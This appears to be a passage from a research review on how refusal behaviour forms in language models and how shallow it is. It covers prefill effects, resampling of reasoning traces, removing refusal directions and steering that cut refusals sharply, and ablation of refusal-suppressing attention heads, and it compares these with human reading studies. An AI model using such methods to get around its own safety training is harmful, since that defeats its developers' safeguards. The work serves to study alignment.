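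Qi and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for much of the effect of prefills, which is that the training data lacks examples where a refusal starts partway through a reply. Small gradients late in a refusal do not explain what a model does after a harmful opening that it never saw in training. When recovery training adds these examples, the correct next token is a refusal word to which the model assigns low probability, so the gradient is large at any distance from the start of the reply.

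Standard training does have some effect at late positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged curriculum, so how much a model can learn at these positions depends not only on their distance from the start of the reply but also on the training method.

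### Other explanations of shallow alignment

Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that training affects a position only if the token there can still change how harmful the finished reply is. The theory covers training that penalizes harm in replies the model writes. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. The gradient at position t is the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the chosen token's log probability. If every possible token at position t leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and the position receives no training signal.

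Young calls the point after which nothing can change the outcome the harm horizon. If a reply's opening decides whether it will be harmful, the horizon comes early and alignment is shallow. But a model that sometimes refuses after a harmful sentence has a later horizon. Young measures how much a position can still affect the outcome by the average variance of the expected harm, hₜ, given the earlier tokens. If the next word after a full stop is equally likely to lead to an expected harm of 0.2 or 1, the variance is 0.16. In the middle of a clause, where the lower-harm option might have a probability of only 1%, the variance is about 0.006. Young's theory would then predict a much stronger training signal at the full stop, even though it comes later.

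Bach and colleagues propose a cause that does depend on distance. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. This account predicts a gradual decline and gives no reason to expect peaks at sentence starts.

In Young's theory, the signal is weak where the outcome is already settled, while in Lyu and colleagues' theory it is weak where the next token is predictable. Both conditions become more common as a reply goes on, but not necessarily with every token.

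### Uncertainty at the start of a new sentence

If predictability limits what training changes, the changes should be concentrated where the next token is hard to predict, including at the start of a new sentence. This is an inference from Lyu and colleagues' argument, and no one appears to have tested it for refusal.

Its first premise, that uncertainty rises again at boundaries, has good support. In *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) studied surprisal, the negative log probability of each token, in texts in six languages. Surprisal rose and fell in cycles, and the strongest cycles matched the length of elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses.

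*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) found that the first two words of a sentence had higher average surprisal than the last two words of the previous sentence in English, German and Bengali. Some of this difference occurs only because a sentence read in isolation has no context. With the earlier discourse available, the difference shrank from 10.6 to 3.3 in English and from 15.7 to 3.4 in German. *HTPO* (2026) similarly found that the most predictable tokens in language models' written reasoning tended to complete a word or sentence.

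Some evidence also suggests that training most changes the tokens the base model was uncertain about, although this evidence concerns general instruction-following more than safety. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on mathematics problems. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's most likely token was different over 90% of the time. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the chat model chose a token that the base model ranked below third.

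Fei and colleagues used this to guide a base model with a few words from a small chat model. In their example, the chat model supplies "Sure, I'd" at the start of the answer and later "So, let's" at the start of a new sentence. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had already found that alignment mostly affects discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. Many of these open a clause, though alignment also had larger effects early in the reply. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) likewise attributes effective training to a minority of tokens about which the model is highly uncertain.

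What a model would learn at these points depends on how it is trained. Imitating refusals would mainly teach it how to begin the second sentence of a refusal, which wouldn't help it refuse after a harmful sentence. DPO also lowers the probability of the harmful reply. If a harmful word within a clause had a probability of 0.99, DPO would lower it only slightly, but it would have a much larger effect on the less predictable word that opens the next harmful sentence. That could make "However" more likely there. Refusals would then tend to start at sentence boundaries because training had changed the model more there, even if the model had represented the harm much earlier.

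### Peaks that averaging would hide

None of the published curves described here can show whether such peaks exist. Qi and colleagues averaged the KL divergence at each position over 330 answers, whose sentences end in different places. If the divergence late in each reply were 2.0 at the first token of a sentence and 0.2 everywhere else, with sentences averaging 20 tokens and their starts spread evenly across positions, the average would be about 0.29 at every position, and the tenfold peaks would not appear in the curve.

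The suppression curve in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* has the same problem, because it averages 200 replies at each position up to 128. Bach and colleagues' curve for Llama 3.1 8B covers only 20 tokens, so it may end before many replies reach a second sentence. Lyu and colleagues also averaged next-token probabilities by position. Their plateau near 0.5 could be an average of nearly certain words within clauses and much less certain ones at the start of sentences.

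Researchers could look for peaks by plotting the divergence against the number of tokens since the last full stop. They would need to do this separately for early and late sentences, so that a general decline with distance from the start of the reply did not obscure the pattern. They would also need harmless replies for comparison, as with probe readings at full stops.

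## Resampling experiments: refusal inside written reasoning

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two fixed markers and starts its answer after the second. It can therefore decide to refuse long before the refusal begins, whether at the end of the user's message, during the reasoning or at the closing marker. Grammar restricts a refusal less than in an ordinary reply, because the answer starts afresh and can open with any words.

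Researchers use resampling to find the point in the reasoning that settles whether the model refuses. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen point, let the model write the rest many times, and count how often it refuses.

### Whether the reasoning matters

Yamaguchi and colleagues first checked whether the reasoning affects the answer. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five public test sets and added 500 borderline ones for this check. Each of four open models generated five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance).

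If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers that follow one reasoning trace would vary as much as answers that follow different traces. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers to one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
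| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall in standard deviation comes from sample size. If a model refused 90% of the time whatever it had written in its reasoning, a set of five answers would be all refusals in 59% of cases and a set of 25 in only 7%, so the average standard deviation would be about a third lower for the sets of five. The fall is not much larger than that in Qwen3-8B, but it is in GPT-OSS-20B. Every model also had some prompts on which the standard deviation dropped from about 0.5 to almost zero, so the outcome on those prompts clearly depended on which trace the model wrote.

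### Cutting the reasoning at sentence ends

To find where in a trace the model decides to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025) for identifying influential sentences in mathematical reasoning. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, they had the model write the rest of the reasoning and an answer ten times.

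The resampling experiment covered two models, with 32 prompts each. The prompts were chosen because different reasoning traces led to opposite outcomes, while answers generated from the same trace nearly always agreed. In DeepSeek's Llama model, the variation between completions dropped sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the trace.

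First sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to very different levels of compliance. For a request about identity theft with stolen credit cards, one of the Llama model's traces began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and another began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The researchers had the model continue from each full sentence 15 times. The average compliance score was 0.98 after the first and 0.00 after the second. DeepSeek's Qwen model, which learned to reason by imitating the same larger model, scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same sentences.

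The first sentence takes on the task as the writer's own, while the second reports someone else's request. The other published examples show the same contrast. Of 28 opening sentences for six prompts, nine state that someone "is asking", and all scored 0.07 or less in the Llama model. Fourteen take on the task without mentioning anyone who asked, and scored between 0.18 and 0.99. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both DeepSeek models inherited the association from their shared teacher, though they did not test the teacher.

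The researchers also suggest that the Llama model may settle so early because it learned to imitate deliberation without having to deliberate. GPT-OSS-20B had reinforcement learning and explicit training to reason about safety rules. But the two models also differ in size, and the researchers tested them on different prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refuses most plainly harmful requests every time, so the prompts selected for it were borderline ones, such as a request for a social media post calling for a ban on surrogacy. Any model may take longer to judge such requests.

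### When the prompt has already settled it

For most prompts, the written reasoning seems to have little effect on whether the model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning. In four models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The word at that position predicted almost nothing by itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, likewise found that probes could often detect a model's choice to call a software tool before the model had reasoned about it.

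This is compatible with the resampling results. Before the first sampled word, a model's hidden states are identical in every run of the same prompt. A probe applied at that point can predict which prompts usually lead to refusal, but it can hardly predict which runs of a given prompt will. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked prompts that the model refuses in some runs and not in others.

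Ri and colleagues also cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. Even at 20%, the answers nearly always agreed. Because they cut by length, many cuts must have fallen mid-clause, so the outcome can be settled before the current sentence ends. But the first fifth of a trace can contain many complete sentences, and any of them could have settled the outcome.

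A model can write a sentence that leans towards refusal without having decided to refuse. Ri and colleagues had three other models label the stance of each sentence, then sampled 100 answers before and after each change of stance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the answer. Most occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

Changing the start of the reasoning has a much larger effect. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same two DeepSeek models and found that a refusal signal dropped at the first generated token. Both models usually begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen model. The drop in the refusal signal is harder to interpret, because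 the Llama model also showed it on harmless prompts.

The same experiment includes a small, incidental test of punctuation. When the forced opening was "Safety first", the two models gave harmful answers 3.8% and 22.7% of the time. With a full stop added, the figures were 3.5% and 25.9%. Completing the sentence made no clear difference, although the models could add the full stop themselves when it was missing.

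### Removing the refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed a refusal direction from every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues had done in ordinary chat models. They computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the reasoning tokens. The table shows the share of 487 new prompts that each model refused.

| Model | No removal | End-of-prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
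|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek's Llama model | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen model | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

On 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, the results were less consistent, with average compliance scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.89. Removal also did more damage than in ordinary chat models, typically lowering scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its traces on the 24 prompts when the end-of-prompt direction was removed.

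The two directions had little in common, which is further evidence that refusal has more than one direction. As with the chat models, removing a direction at every position gives no information about boundaries.

One reason for the mixed results may be that the written reasoning preserves a refusal, so a refusal signal erased at one token can return when the model processes that text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek's Llama model away from refusing. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when they deleted it and 94% when the model rewrote it under steering. After they stopped steering, the rewritten text alone kept about half of the effect.

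### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect refusal, using refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then applied it to each token as models reasoned about harmful requests. In several models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose and levelled off at about the same level as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, a pattern they call the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

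In these models, the refusal score drops sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, which form a stronger boundary than any full stop. If refusal signals generally gathered at boundaries, the score should be high there. A boundary's effect on refusal evidently depends on what training has taught the model to do next.

The high score before the cliff may partly reflect harm detection rather than a decision to refuse, because the probe's two sets of training examples differed in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refused. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a separation between concern and refusal in a medical model. Signs of concern appeared while the model read 11 of 14 requests that it later refused, but a refusal stance appeared mainly once it began to answer. In other cases, the model showed the same concern but never formed a refusal stance.

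Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to attention heads that push the refusal score down. Switching off a small share of them reduced harmful answers to below 10%. They identified these heads at the last tokens but seem to have switched them off throughout the text, so the result does not show that refusal is lost at the last tokens. When they cut the reasoning short and closed it early, the cliff shrank and refusals became more common, so the closing marker can't be the whole cause.

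The resampling results also suggest an earlier cause in some cases. Yin and colleagues included DeepSeek's Llama model in their study. On the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, that model's outcomes hardly varied after the first few sentences, so whatever happened at the closing marker followed from text written much earlier.

### What resampling at every token would add

Let qₜ be the probability that the answer will be a refusal, given the first t tokens of the reasoning. For a sentence that starts after token a and ends at token b,

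q_b − q_a = (qₐ₊₁ − qₐ) + (qₐ₊₂ − qₐ₊₁) + … + (q_b − q_b₋₁)

Cutting only at sentence ends gives the total on the left, which would be the same whether the whole change came from the third word or from the full stop. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether refusal was settled at a boundary or inside a sentence. The same limitation applies to *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), in which Chan, Yong and Bach cut at sentence ends to keep the shortened reasoning coherent and read hidden states only at the last token of each sentence.

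Two of the identity-theft openings share the words "I'm trying to figure out how". One continues with "someone might commit" and scored 0.98, and the other continues with "to educate someone" and scored 0.18. The words that made the difference must come after the shared part, but they could have taken effect immediately or only once the sentence was complete.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token, using GPT-3.5 on ordinary question-answering tasks. At each position in an answer, they substituted every reasonably probable alternative token and sampled many continuations. They then used a statistical test to find sudden changes in the distribution of final answers. A single token, even a punctuation mark or a space, sometimes changed the outcome. In one example, the correct answer was the most likely outcome for 33 tokens,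 and then a wrong answer became the most likely.

No one appears to have published a resampling study of refusal inside written reasoning. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) outlines the procedure for finding where a single joke turned toxic. In mathematical reasoning, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that 83% of its branching points fell "right after or in the middle of" a key step. That figure combines the two positions, but a test of the boundary account would need to separate them.

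Even token-by-token resampling could miss a decision made at a full stop. The probability of refusal before a token is the average over everything the model might write next, so a token with probability p can change it by at most 1 − p. A full stop with a probability of 0.99 can therefore change the probability of refusal by at most 0.01, even if the model selects refusal entirely at that token. The first word of the next sentence is usually less predictable and can produce a much larger change. Resampling shows which words change the probability of an outcome, but the model may compute that outcome at a different token.

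Researchers could avoid this problem by forcing an answer: they would insert the closing marker after each token in turn and record how often the model refuses straight away. If the boundary account is right, the refusal rate should jump when the cut moves from just before the full stop to just after it. If the grammar account is right, the rate should already be high mid-clause once the harm is plain, because the marker removes the grammatical obstacle to refusing. Reasoning that ends mid-sentence is unusual input for a model, so the test would need harmless and borderline prompts for comparison. Ri and colleagues may already have suitable data, which they would need to sort by whether each cut fell at the end of a sentence.

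Resampling at every token need not take much compute, because sentence-level resampling already shows which sentences are worth examining. For two 20-token openings to the identity-theft prompt, 15 completions per token would come to 600 completions.

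## Human reading: what happens at the ends of clauses and sentences

People spend longer on the last word of a clause or sentence than on other words, and psychologists have disagreed for more than forty years about why. Some think readers finish working out the meaning there, while others think they mostly just pause at the punctuation. The dispute resembles the one between the boundary and grammar accounts of refusal, and psychologists have an experimental design for studying it that nobody seems to have tried on refusal.

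### How researchers measure reading

In eye tracking, a camera records where a reader is looking. The eyes pause on one word for around a fifth of a second, then jump to another. Each pause is called a fixation. Most jumps go forward, but some, called regressions, go back to earlier text. Gaze duration is the total time a reader spends on a word before the eyes first leave it.

In self-paced reading, participants press a button to see each new word, and the time between presses is the reading time. Researchers can also record brain potentials, which are small voltage changes at the scalp, and average them over many sentences to find the typical response to a kind of word.

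### Work left until the end

The extra time readers spend at the end of a clause or sentence is called the wrap-up effect. The name comes from Just and Carpenter's *A Theory of Reading* (1980). They had people read texts of about 150 words and related the gaze duration on each word to properties such as its syllable count, its frequency and whether it ended a sentence.

Just and Carpenter assumed that readers interpret each word while looking at it, and leave for wrap-up only what they cannot settle at once. *The Sentence Wrap-up Dogma* (Stowe, Kaan and colleagues, 2018) quotes Just and Carpenter's list of these tasks: finding what a pronoun or other expression refers to, working out how clauses are related, and dealing with inconsistencies. Even the original integration account therefore held that most understanding happens before the end of the sentence.

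Kliegl and colleagues (1982) objected that the study had confounded perceptual factors with linguistic ones. This is a particular problem for final words, which differ from other words both in their place in the sentence and in what is printed next to them.

A memory experiment gives some support to the integration account. In Jarvella's 1971 study, which Stowe and colleagues describe, people's word-for-word memory of what they had heard dropped by about 30% across a sentence boundary, even with the number of intervening words held constant. Memory dropped similarly at clause boundaries. People seem to keep the exact words until a clause ends and then retain mainly the meaning. If so, they have good reason to resolve problems before they forget the wording.

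Rayner, Kambe and Duffy (2000), in *The effect of clause wrap-up on eye movements during reading*, tested the integration account with passages in which a category noun, such as "sport", referred back to either a typical member of the category, such as football, or a less typical one, such as curling. The category noun ended its clause in some passages but not in others.

Readers looked longer at the noun when the earlier word was less typical, and longer when the noun ended its clause. They looked back at earlier text more often from clause-final nouns. When they moved forward, their eyes jumped further, which suggests that the clause boundary affected where they looked next as well as when they moved on.

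### A pause for punctuation

Readers might slow down at the end of a clause without doing extra work to understand it. *Punctuation and intonation effects on clause and sentence wrap-up* (Hirotani, Frazier and Rayner, 2006) reports three eye-tracking experiments that tested this.

In the first, they compared clauses with and without a comma at the end. The comma made readers spend longer at the end of the clause but less time on the whole sentence. Both kinds of clause needed the same integration, so the comma itself caused the longer pause.

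The second experiment used commas after something much shorter than a clause, as in "John, go to the library for me". A name gives readers very little to integrate, yet they paused about as long after it as after a full clause, according to Stowe and colleagues. Hirotani and colleagues explain this by implicit intonation, the idea that silent readers imagine how a sentence would sound and so pause where a speaker would, in this case after "John".

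The intonation account worked for names and parenthetical remarks, but not for relative clauses that add an aside, such as "who lives next door" in "My brother, who lives next door, is a nurse". After a third experiment on these clauses, the researchers kept the account by assuming that readers pay less attention to asides. This assumption is plausible, but they added it to explain a result the account had not predicted.

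### Why it matters whether two effects interact

Both accounts predict longer reading times at boundaries, but they differ over whether the extra time should depend on how hard the text is. If readers leave difficult integration until the end of a clause, difficulty should slow them more there than in the middle. If they simply pause at the end, difficulty should slow them equally in both places.

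Writing T for the reading time on a word, the quantity to measure is

I = [T(final, hard) − T(final, easy)] − [T(medial, hard) − T(medial, easy)]

Suppose an easy word takes 300 ms to read in the middle of a clause and 340 ms at the end. If a hard word takes 330 ms in the middle and 370 ms at the end, difficulty adds 30 ms in both places and I is zero. If the hard word instead takes 300 ms in the middle and 420 ms at the end, difficulty adds nothing in the middle and 80 ms at the end, so readers have put off dealing with it and I is 80 ms. When I is not zero, difficulty and position interact.

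Stowe and colleagues report that in the experiment by Rayner and colleagues, a less typical earlier word slowed readers by a similar amount whether or not the category noun ended its clause. Readers apparently worked out what "sport" referred to as soon as they reached it.

Warren, White and Reichle tested this more directly in *Investigating the causes of wrap-up effects* (2009). They varied how difficult a word was to integrate, and placed it before a full stop, before a comma that ended a clause, or in mid-clause. First fixations were longest before the full stop and shortest in mid-clause. Words that were harder to integrate also slowed readers, but again the two effects did not interact.

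This result counts against the idea that readers do postponed work during the pause, because more work should then have meant a longer pause. Readers may still integrate some material at boundaries, since a check that takes the same time for every sentence would also add a constant amount, and an experiment can miss a small interaction. Warren and colleagues also ran simulations with E-Z Reader, a computer model of eye movements. *Using E-Z reader to model the effects of higher level language processing*, by Reichle, Warren and McConnell, had extended the model to cover the effects of comprehension. Warren and colleagues' own explanation combined perception, implicit intonation and integration.

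### Understanding in the middle of a clause

Overwhelming evidence shows that readers do not wait until the end of a clause or sentence to start interpreting its words. Some of the clearest evidence comes from sentences that mislead them. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* notes that readers commonly look back when a word rules out the structure they had preferred. They can be misled in this way only if they have already chosen a structure.

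The same is true of word meanings. Stowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Daneman and Carpenter with the sentence "There is a sewer near our home who makes terrific suits". Readers slowed down right after "who", the word that shows the sewer is a person. Researchers often cited an earlier experiment, which used "He saw tears in her brown dress", as evidence for wrap-up. But the word that reveals the misreading, "dress", is also the last word of that sentence, so the slowing may have had nothing to do with the sentence ending.

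People also immediately relate words to earlier sentences. In a brain potential study by Van Berkum and colleagues, participants read "He had been very slow that morning" after a context that led them to expect "quick". Their brains responded to "slow" at once, whether it came at the end of the sentence or in the middle.

However, readers can notice a problem before they act on it. In an experiment by Braze and colleagues, which Stowe and colleagues also review, readers looked back from a grammatical error as soon as they reached it. They seldom did so for errors of meaning, and many of their backward eye movements began in the last phrase of the sentence. Other studies show that readers slow down as soon as they reach an error of meaning. Readers thus seem to notice the problem mid-clause but often wait for the rest of the sentence before trying to resolve it, perhaps because the remaining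 words might make sense of it.

This is probably the best human parallel to a model that detects harm mid-clause and refuses at the full stop, since harm also depends on meaning. The parallel is loose, because a harmful instruction usually makes sense, and a reader who looks back is trying to understand the sentence rather than reject it.

### Brain potentials at the last word

Many researchers who study brain potentials avoid measuring the last word of a sentence because they expect wrap-up to distort the response. Stowe and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this belief and found it weak.

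Two brain responses are central to their argument. An unexpected word typically produces an N400, a negative wave about 300 to 500 ms after the word appears. A grammatical problem typically produces a P600, a positive wave that comes later. If integration worked differently at the end of a sentence, the same error should produce different waves there than it does earlier, but in most studies it did not. For example, two German experiments used the same grammatical gender errors, but one left out the phrase after the error so that the error came last. The results were almost identical.

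The last word does produce an extra positive wave, but the wave was much the same after highly predictable sentences as after grammatical nonsense, which has no coherent message to integrate. Stowe and colleagues found no study in which a factor expected to make wrap-up harder changed the wave.

Researchers had also pointed to a negative wave at the end of sentences that contained an earlier error. In the two studies that recorded responses to the words between the error and the end of the sentence, this wave had already begun before the last word. In another study, the wave disappeared for grammatical errors when participants only read the sentences instead of judging whether they were acceptable.

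Such judgements affect reading times too. In a 2006 study by Kuperberg and colleagues, participants decided after each sentence whether it was acceptable. They spent longer on the last word of acceptable sentences than on the last word of sentences with an earlier error. Stowe and colleagues suggest that readers had already made up their minds if they had seen an error, but otherwise still had to decide.

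A chat model is in a similar position because it always has to choose between continuing and refusing. If it resembled these readers, it would select refusal once the harm was clear but express it only at the end of the sentence, as in the grammar account. If the harm became clear only at the end, selection and expression would happen close together.

Stowe and colleagues found one study with a clear interaction between position and integration, again by Kuperberg and colleagues. Participants read that a fair-skinned woman had sunburn, after a context that stated the cause, left it to be inferred, or made it unlikely. At the end of the sentence, "sunburn" was easier to process (it produced a smaller N400) when the cause was either stated or left to be inferred. In the middle of the sentence, it was easier to process only when the cause was stated. Some inferences may therefore have to wait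 for the end of a sentence. This allows for a limited version of the boundary account, in which a model refuses mid-clause when the harm is explicit but only at a boundary when it has to infer the harm from several pieces of information.

### Rereading and the demands of the task

If the wrap-up effect comes from integration, it should be larger in readers who have more reason to understand the text. Andrews and Veldre (2020), in *Wrapping up Sentence Comprehension*, asked questions after either a quarter of their passages or all of them. People read more slowly overall when every passage had questions, but the wrap-up effect hardly changed.

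The passages had a full stop, a comma or no punctuation at a boundary. Punctuation mainly made people reread earlier text, and less proficient readers did this more. This looks more like repair than a pause for imagined intonation, since someone who is only pausing has no reason to look back.

An earlier study by Stine-Morrow and colleagues also found that punctuation prompted rereading. When a clause boundary had no punctuation, readers showed a larger wrap-up effect at the end of the sentence. They seem to have postponed the work from one boundary to the next, which is known as "pay now or pay later". If readers paused for a fixed time at each punctuation mark, the second pause would not have grown when the first mark was missing.

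Which account seems right can therefore depend on the measure. *Parafoveal preview during reading* (2011) likewise found that wrap-up effects varied between measures, and suggested that they may depend on the text. Much of the evidence for a simple pause comes from how long readers first look at a word, while evidence from rereading gives more support to integration.

### Children and line breaks

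Children are a useful test because they spend more effort recognizing words and have less left for combining them. *The Development of Wrap-Up Processes in Text Reading* (Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder, 2018) followed 65 German-speaking children from Grade 2 to Grade 4 and compared them with 23 adults. The participants read excerpts from children's books in which many lines ended mid-sentence, so the study could compare the end of a sentence with the end of a line, which is a visual boundary with no grammatical meaning.

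The table compares the last word with words that did not end a clause, sentence or line, after adjusting for word length and frequency.

| Readers | Gaze duration, end of sentence | Chance of looking back, end of sentence | Gaze duration, end of line | Chance of looking back, end of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 | +38 ms | +9 points | No clear effect | +9 points |
| Grade 3 | +26 ms | +14 points | −26 ms | +4 points |
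| Grade 4 | +22 ms | +15 points | −35 ms | No clear effect |
| Adults | No clear effect | +22 points | −30 ms | No clear effect |

As readers get older, they look back more often at the end of a sentence and linger less on its last word. At line breaks, the youngest children often looked back, while adults sped up. Experienced readers have evidently learned which boundaries matter. The speed-up at line breaks may be visual, since there is no next word to the right to start processing.

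The newlines that Zhang and colleagues inserted carried only a weak harm signal, so a visible break alone was not enough for language models either.

Other results favour integration. The effect was larger after sentences of 17 words than after sentences of seven. Adults spent an extra 121 ms rereading at the end of the longer ones. Children also showed a larger effect at the end of German subordinate clauses, where the verb comes last and readers have to wait for it to know what happened. Commas made no difference, contrary to what Hirotani and colleagues had found in English. Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder suggest that German's strict comma rules may explain this.

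Adjusting for word length and frequency reduced the estimated extra time that the Grade 2 children spent on the last word of a sentence from 167 ms (665 ms against 498 ms) to 38 ms. Most of the original difference arose because words at the end of a sentence tend to be longer and rarer. Probe readings in language models may need a similar adjustment, because the last word of a clause may more often be a noun that names the harmful object.

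### Chinese readers speed up

Nearly all the early evidence came from languages that put spaces between words. In Chinese, which doesn't, the effect is absent or reversed. Xue, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *No wrap-up effect in Chinese reading*, placed target words in the middle or at the end of sentences. People read the words at the end as fast as those in the middle or faster, depending on the measure. The visual complexity of the characters made no difference.

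Wu and Kit (2026), in *Reverse wrap-up effects by reading scenario, boundary salience, and word position*, found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset, which records the eye movements of 98 people reading 300 separate sentences and seven longer passages. Gaze durations were shorter at the end of a clause or sentence than inside it, by 11 ms in the passages and 23 ms in the separate sentences. Total reading time did not reliably differ overall.

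These figures may exaggerate the reversal. Wu and Kit counted punctuation marks as final words, and the marks made up 38% of sentence-final items. Since a comma needs less reading than a word, this alone would lower the average. The experiment by Xue and colleagues is better evidence, because they chose the target words and varied their position.

Wu and Kit think Chinese punctuation has two effects. It prompts readers to integrate what they have read, which slows them down, but it also shows where a word ends, which speeds them up because Chinese has no spaces between words. They think the second effect is larger in ordinary text, but point out that earlier studies found slower reading at boundaries in Chinese when the sentences were ambiguous and readers had more to resolve.

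In the passages, readers spent longest on the first word after a boundary. Average gaze duration was 212 ms on the word before a comma, 194 ms on the comma and 227 ms on the word after it. Wu and Kit suggest that this is because the first word of a new sentence is harder to predict. A researcher who measured only the last word of a clause would have missed this slowing. Researchers probing a language model could likewise miss an effect if they covered the full stop but not the start of the next sentence.

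The Chinese results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which every competent reader must stop to integrate at the end of a sentence. The effect of a boundary seems to depend on the writing system and on how the reader has learned to use boundaries. Language models with different training may well use them differently too.

### Predicting the pause with language models

The strongest recent evidence for integration comes from *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022). They used language models to measure how predictable each word was, then tested whether the predictability of earlier words helped explain how long people spent at the end of a clause or sentence.

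Their measure starts from surprisal, which is higher for less predictable words. For the first T words of a sentence, they calculated

INF⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σₜ s(wₜ)ᵏ

where s(wₜ) is the surprisal of word t and the sum runs from 1 to T. With k = 0, the formula simply counts the words. With k = 1, it gives their total surprisal. Larger values of k give extra weight to very surprising words. For example, four words with surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same total as four with surprisals of 1, 1, 1 and 5. With k = 2, the first set gives 16 and the second 28.

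Meister and colleagues used English reading times from eye tracking and self-paced reading, and computed surprisal with GPT-2 and two other language models. They first predicted reading times from the length, frequency and surprisal of the current word and the words just before it. They then added INF and checked whether this improved predictions on held-out data.

Adding INF often improved predictions of reading time at the ends of clauses and sentences, but helped much less in the middle of sentences. People spent longer at these endings when the earlier text was more surprising. Surprisal was usually more useful than the number of words, and a few very surprising words possibly mattered more than the total, though these differences were often within the margin of error. The effect was stronger in eye tracking than in self-paced reading, and strongest in measures that included rereading.

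When the earlier part of a sentence was difficult, people read more slowly at the boundary but hardly any more slowly before it. This is close to the interaction that Rayner and Warren and their colleagues did not find. Meister and colleagues conclude that the pause cannot have a fixed length, and that people may use it to resolve earlier ambiguities.

The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of difficulty. Rayner and colleagues made one particular word harder to integrate, and readers dealt with that word immediately. Meister and colleagues measured difficulty over the whole sentence so far, and readers may have been unable to resolve some of that difficulty until later.

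Some of the link between surprisal and pausing could also come from the type of punctuation mark. INF grows as a sentence goes on, so it tends to be larger at the full stop than at an earlier comma. Full stops also produce longer pauses than commas, and Meister and colleagues analysed the two together. Punctuation is unlikely to explain the whole link, because the number of words should then have predicted the pauses about as well as surprisal did. Meister and colleagues do not claim that surprising text causes the pauses. An experiment that changed the surprisal of earlier words while keeping the punctuation and the last word the same would be more convincing.

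Readers understand most words as they reach them, and punctuation alone can make them pause. The findings on rereading, sentence length and surprisal suggest that readers also do some integration at clause and sentence boundaries, at least in English and German.

### The same design for a language model

The integration account corresponds to the boundary account of refusal, and the punctuation account corresponds to the grammar account, in which the end of a clause is only an opportunity to refuse. The human results do not show which is true of models, but the design used by Warren and colleagues would help to find out. Researchers would vary the strength of the evidence for harm instead of the difficulty of a word.

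A researcher could reuse the earlier invented instructions for crushing two tablets into "your own tea" or "your sister's tea". The first is weak evidence of harm and the second is strong evidence. After "tea", the researcher would add either a full stop or a word such as "with", which keeps the clause open, and record the probability that the model begins to refuse at the next token. For each tea, the text before the added token would be the same in both versions, and so would the distance from the start of the reply.

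Probabilities are misleading here. Suppose strong evidence multiplies the odds of a refusal by 20, and a full stop independently multiplies them by 50.

| Added token | Weak evidence of harm | Strong evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A word that continues the clause | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| A full stop | 4.8% | 50.0% |

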